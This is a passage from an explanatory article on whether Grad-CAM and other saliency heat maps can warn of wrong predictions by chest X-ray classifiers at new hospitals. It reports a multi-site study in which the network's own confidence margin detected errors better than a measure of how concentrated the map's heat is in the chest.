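Only XRAI beat the fixed mask. Grad-CAM did about as well as the mask on collapsed lungs and worse on pneumonia. Overlap with disease is therefore weak evidence that a map describes a particular patient, because each disease tends to appear in the same parts of the chest.

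Grad-CAM passed the weight randomization test, but XRAI failed it. Arun and colleagues also trained the same network design twice and compared the maps from the two networks. For collapsed lungs, the structural similarity between the two sets of Grad-CAM maps fell below their chosen minimum of 0.5. That minimum is arbitrary, and two equally accurate networks may use different features, so the low similarity doesn't necessarily mean Grad-CAM is flawed.

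A heat map can also stay the same while the network gets worse. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered chest X-rays in ways that experts found hard to detect. The AUROC of a commercial prototype fell by 8.6%, but its heat maps did not change, so a warning based on them would have missed the drop.

### Two networks and 303,768 decisions

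Chapagai and colleagues trained both networks on X-rays from the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The second network was ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides each X-ray into 400 patches. Each combination of an X-ray and a finding counts as one decision.

| Test site | X-rays | Findings | Decisions per network | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH, the training hospital | 21,834 | 12 | 262,008 | Written radiology reports |
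| Stanford Hospital | 720 | 8 | 5,760 | Agreement of three or five radiologists |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 3,000 | 12 | 36,000 | Agreement of five radiologists |

Of the 303,768 decisions, 86% come from the training hospital. The results for Stanford are much less certain, especially for rare findings. Only 16 of its X-rays showed a collapsed lung, and 10 showed a lung lesion.

The network flags a finding when its predicted probability exceeds a cut-off, which the researchers tuned for each finding on NIH data. For the DenseNet, 64% of flags were false positives at NIH, 47% at Stanford and 57% in Hanoi, so a method that could identify them would be valuable.

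The networks still ranked patients fairly well at the new hospitals. The DenseNet's average AUROC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 on the eight findings labelled at Stanford, and rose from 0.829 to 0.893 on ten findings in Hanoi, where the labels were probably cleaner. But the cut-offs transferred badly. The DenseNet detected 42.4% of pulmonary edema (fluid in the lungs) cases at NIH but only 0.8% at Stanford, even though its AUROC for edema there was 0.83. Retuning the cut-offs on local X-rays could correct much of this without any heat map.

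### Where the hottest point fell

Chapagai and colleagues compared their maps with the radiologists' points from the Stanford benchmark. On 520 findings, the hit rate was 0.575 for Grad-CAM on the DenseNet, 0.381 for Grad-CAM on the transformer, and 0.888 for the radiologists. These networks had a harder task than those of Saporta and colleagues, who combined 30 networks trained on Stanford X-rays and excluded findings that the networks had missed.

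Hit rates varied widely between findings. The DenseNet's was 0.964 for an enlarged heart at NIH but 0.053 for pleural thickening in Hanoi. An enlarged heart is big and always in about the same place. Pleural thickening is often a thin band along the edge of the lung, while one cell of the DenseNet's last layer covers a tenth of the image's width. The transformer's hottest point never fell on an infiltration or a collapsed lung at NIH.

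At Stanford, the DenseNet's hit rate rose from 0.541 for all outlined findings to 0.687 for those it had flagged. This is some evidence that the model uses the visible disease when it flags a finding correctly. But a new hospital can't use the hit rate to detect errors, because calculating it requires an outline of the finding, which doesn't exist for a false positive.

### A measure that needs no outline

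Chapagai and colleagues instead measured how strongly the heat is concentrated in the chest, which they call anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the attribution inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If 80% of the attribution lies in a region that covers 50% of the image, the enrichment is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. A uniform map has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image corrects for differences in how hospitals crop their X-rays. If a hospital crops so tightly that the chest covers 80% of the image, a map with 80% of its attribution in the chest is no more concentrated there than a uniform map.

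Software finds the chest region by outlining the lungs and heart and drawing a slightly enlarged shape around them. This region contained 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal, depending on the site, so a map focused on the disease should have high enrichment.

Enrichment is a lenient test, however, because heat on the wrong lung counts as much as heat on the lesion. The measure could detect a network that relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image, but not one that mistakes a normal shadow in the chest for disease.

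For the DenseNet, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags at every site. Fewer than 3% of its flags had enrichment below 1, so heat outside the chest was too rare to explain most of the errors. Grad-CAM's maps for the transformer were much closer to uniform, with medians between 0.98 and 1.21.

Enrichment did change between hospitals. For flags of an enlarged heart, the DenseNet's median fell from 1.94 at NIH to 1.71 at Stanford. Its enrichment was lower at Stanford for five of the six findings with enough flags, but its median over all findings hardly moved because Stanford had a different mix of findings. The transformer's overall median rose by 0.20. A hospital could use such changes to detect that its X-rays differ from the training data, but the direction of a change doesn't show whether the network has become less reliable.

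### Confidence gave the better warning

The obvious alternative to a heat map is the network's own confidence. Chapagai and colleagues measured this by the margin, the distance between the class score and the score at the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off for a finding is a probability of 20%, which corresponds to a class score of −1.39. A prediction of 50% has a class score of 0 and a margin of 1.39, while a prediction of 21% has a margin of only 0.06.

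The researchers compared the two signals by their AUROC for detecting errors rather than disease, which is the chance that a random correct flag scores higher than a random wrong one. They also combined the margin with a second measure of confidence, how closely the predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image agree. They fitted this combination on half of the NIH test patients, with and without enrichment, and tested it on the other half and at the new hospitals.

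| Network and site | Enrichment | Margin | Margin and mirror agreement | The same plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

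The margin beat enrichment in all six rows. Adding enrichment to confidence raised the AUROC by at most 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either network at any site. Chapagai and colleagues specified this test before the analysis, so they could not have picked it because of its result.

Confidence was itself only a modest guide to which flags were wrong. If a hospital in Hanoi had kept only the half of the DenseNet's flags with the largest margins, the share of wrong flags would have fallen from 56.6% to 42.1%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment instead would have lowered it to 50.3%. At NIH, keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have raised the share from 63.6% to 64.8%.

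Enrichment failed to beat the network's confidence, which is a simple measure but has also been hard to beat with methods designed to detect errors. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared more advanced confidence scores with the plain probability from the network, and none did consistently better across its datasets.

### A rule that reversed in Hanoi

In Hanoi, adding enrichment made error detection worse for the DenseNet, lowering the AUROC from 0.669 to 0.646. At NIH, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often than other flags with the same confidence. The fitted rule therefore gave enrichment a weight of −0.071, so an increase of one standard deviation lowered the estimated odds of a correct flag by about 7%. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the rule on labelled X-rays from Hanoi, the weight was +0.348, and the same increase raised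 the estimated odds by about 42%.

The refitted rule had the right sign but still gave no clear benefit. Its AUROC was 0.009 higher with enrichment than without (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024).

The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. Suppose every flag for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9 and every flag for an infiltration has 1.4. Each hospital has 100 flags of both kinds:

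| Finding | Enrichment | Correct flags, first hospital | Correct flags, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 1.9 | 30 | 70 |
| Infiltration | 1.4 | 40 | 30 |

Enrichment never varies within a finding, so it cannot separate correct flags from wrong ones there. Over all flags, its AUROC for detecting errors is 0.45 at the first hospital and 0.70 at the second. The map seems to detect errors at the second hospital only because enrichment indicates which finding the network flagged, and the program already has that information.

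The real data show a similar pattern. When Chapagai and colleagues analysed each finding separately, the DenseNet's median AUROC for enrichment was 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, much closer than the pooled values of 0.484 and 0.618. This supports the explanation but is not conclusive, because they added the analysis later and most of the groups were small.

Differences in the labels and X-rays may also have contributed. Some of the "false positives" at NIH were probably real findings that the written reports had left out, so their heat maps would look like those of correct flags. But noisy labels can't fully explain the poor result, because enrichment did no better than guessing at Stanford, where radiologists had agreed on the labels. The beam passed from back to front in all the X-rays from Hanoi, compared with 62% of those at NIH.

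### Why a confident mistake looks plausible

The pooling head partly explains why the maps failed to reveal wrong flags. In networks with this head, the cells of the class activation map add up to the number of cells × (class score − bias). A wrong flag therefore has as much net evidence in its map as a correct flag with the same score. For example, if the bias is −3 and both flags have a score of 2, both maps on the DenseNet's grid of 100 cells add up to 100 × (2 + 3) = 500.

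The identity does not specify where that evidence lies. But the network has learned to respond to patterns that look like disease, and most of these are in the chest. A nipple, for example, can cast a round shadow that resembles a lung nodule. If the network misclassifies the shadow as a nodule, a faithful map should highlight it, and the highlighted area will be inside the chest region, where a nodule could plausibly appear.

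Enrichment measures the location of the evidence rather than its total amount, so it doesn't simply repeat the margin. For flagged findings, the rank correlation between the two stayed between -0.15 and 0.15, which makes them nearly independent. But enrichment was only weakly related to whether the flag was correct.

A more faithful map would not solve this problem, because Grad-CAM before the ReLU already gives the exact contribution of each cell in this DenseNet. Networks designed to be interpretable have the same limitation. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that bases its prediction on separate patches of the X-ray. Its average AUROC on ten findings was nearly the same as a standard network's (0.907 compared with 0.908). Such a design can show which patches produced a false positive, but the reader still has to judge whether those patches show disease.

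In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) examine false positives in the same Hanoi collection and also warn that a plausible heat map can accompany a wrong prediction. Chapagai and colleagues add that this happens at other hospitals and with a transformer, which has no pooling head, so the identity is not the only reason for it.

### Randomized weights, LIME and SHAP

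Both networks passed a weight randomization test, which confirms only that their Grad-CAM maps depend on training. After Chapagai and colleagues replaced the final layer's weights with random numbers, the rank correlation between the old and new maps averaged 0.03 for the DenseNet and −0.13 for the transformer. The DenseNet result is hardly surprising, since its class activation map uses the final layer's weights.

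The researchers also repeated the error detection test with LIME and SHAP, on up to 500 X-rays per site. LIME hid regions of each X-ray and fitted a simple model to the resulting changes in the network's output. SHAP averaged gradients between each X-ray and reference X-rays from NIH.

For the DenseNet, LIME and SHAP reproduced the change between hospitals, so it is not specific to Grad-CAM. The AUROC for detecting errors rose from 0.496 at NIH to 0.600 in Hanoi with LIME enrichment, and from 0.454 to 0.556 with SHAP. For the transformer, the AUROC for both methods stayed between 0.470 and 0.544 at every site.

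The methods often disagreed about which flags had concentrated maps, as the rank correlations between their enrichment values show:

| Methods compared | DenseNet | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM and SHAP | 0.66 to 0.79 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| Grad-CAM and LIME | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.22 |
| LIME and SHAP | 0.06 to 0.45 | 0.51 to 0.62 |

The ranges cover the three sites. Where two cells in a column match, they give the joint range for both comparisons. Two maps can disagree even when the correlation is high, because one could highlight the left lung and the other the right, with the same enrichment.

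*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, advises against choosing the map that matches clinical intuition when methods disagree, because that invites confirmation bias. It recommends checking validation data and reporting large differences to the supplier or the hospital's informatics team. The amount of disagreement might help detect errors, but Chapagai and colleagues did not test this. They tested only how concentrated the heat was in the chest. A measure specific to each finding, such as the share of heat on the heart for an enlarged heart, might do better. They also used only late-layer Grad-CAM maps, and maps from intermediate layers could contain information that these lack.

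### More favourable results

Heat maps did better at detecting missed findings. When the DenseNet missed a disease, its map was usually more concentrated in the chest than when it correctly found nothing. In Hanoi, when a missed finding was paired with a correct negative, the missed finding had the more concentrated map in 78% of pairs. Chapagai and colleagues interpret these cases as near misses, in which strong evidence for the disease falls just short of the cut-off.

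The margin already captures most of this information. Adding enrichment to a rule fitted at NIH raised the AUROC for missed findings by at most 0.008. When the rule was refitted on local labels, adding enrichment raised the DenseNet's AUROC by 0.030 at Stanford and 0.024 in Hanoi, and the transformer's by 0.052 at Stanford. These gains are real, but they require labelled X-rays from the new hospital. Chapagai and colleagues recommend using such X-rays to retune the cut-offs and confidence scores instead.

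Information from inside the network may still improve on confidence if researchers use it differently. Shin and Kim (2026) explain in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that confidence misses some changes in a network's hidden features. For example, when a class score is the sum of two features, values of 3 and 1 give the same score as values of 1 and 3, even if the network saw only the first combination in training. Many detectors based on hidden features do no better than confidence because they measure how well separated the classes are, which confidence already reflects.

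Shin and Kim's detector, CANARY, matched or improved on plain confidence in 382 of 385 tests with changed images, across five networks. The gains were larger where confidence was less reliable. This is evidence that confidence can be improved on, but the tests used general photographs rather than X-rays, and the detector is not a heat map.

Some studies of readers also support the use of heat maps. Chapagai and colleagues did not test readers, who might notice details that a single number leaves out. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists read 912 CT images, first without Grad-CAM heat maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they took about 25% less time. But some of the improvement may come from having seen the images before. A control group that read the images twice without heat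 maps would measure that effect.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of many kinds of medical AI, includes 13 studies that measured how explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In two studies, explanations of wrong advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI, which could help them reject that advice.

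*Fool Me Once?* (2024) distinguished correct from incorrect explanations. Participants who reported a finding were most likely to call it "definitely present" when both the AI's advice and its explanation were correct, which suggests that readers respond to the quality of an explanation. The type of explanation, visual or textual, had no significant effect on their certainty.

High ratings from clinicians also don't show that heat maps can warn of errors. In *PulmoX-Net*, clinicians gave 100 Grad-CAM maps of chest X-rays an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. In 95% of the maps, the heat at least partly matched the expected location of the abnormality. But the network had classified all 100 X-rays correctly. The heat for the DenseNet's wrong flags was as concentrated in the chest as the heat for its correct ones, so maps of wrong predictions might have scored just as well. To find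 out, researchers could ask clinicians to rate a mix of maps from correct and incorrect predictions, without telling them which are which, and compare the ratings.
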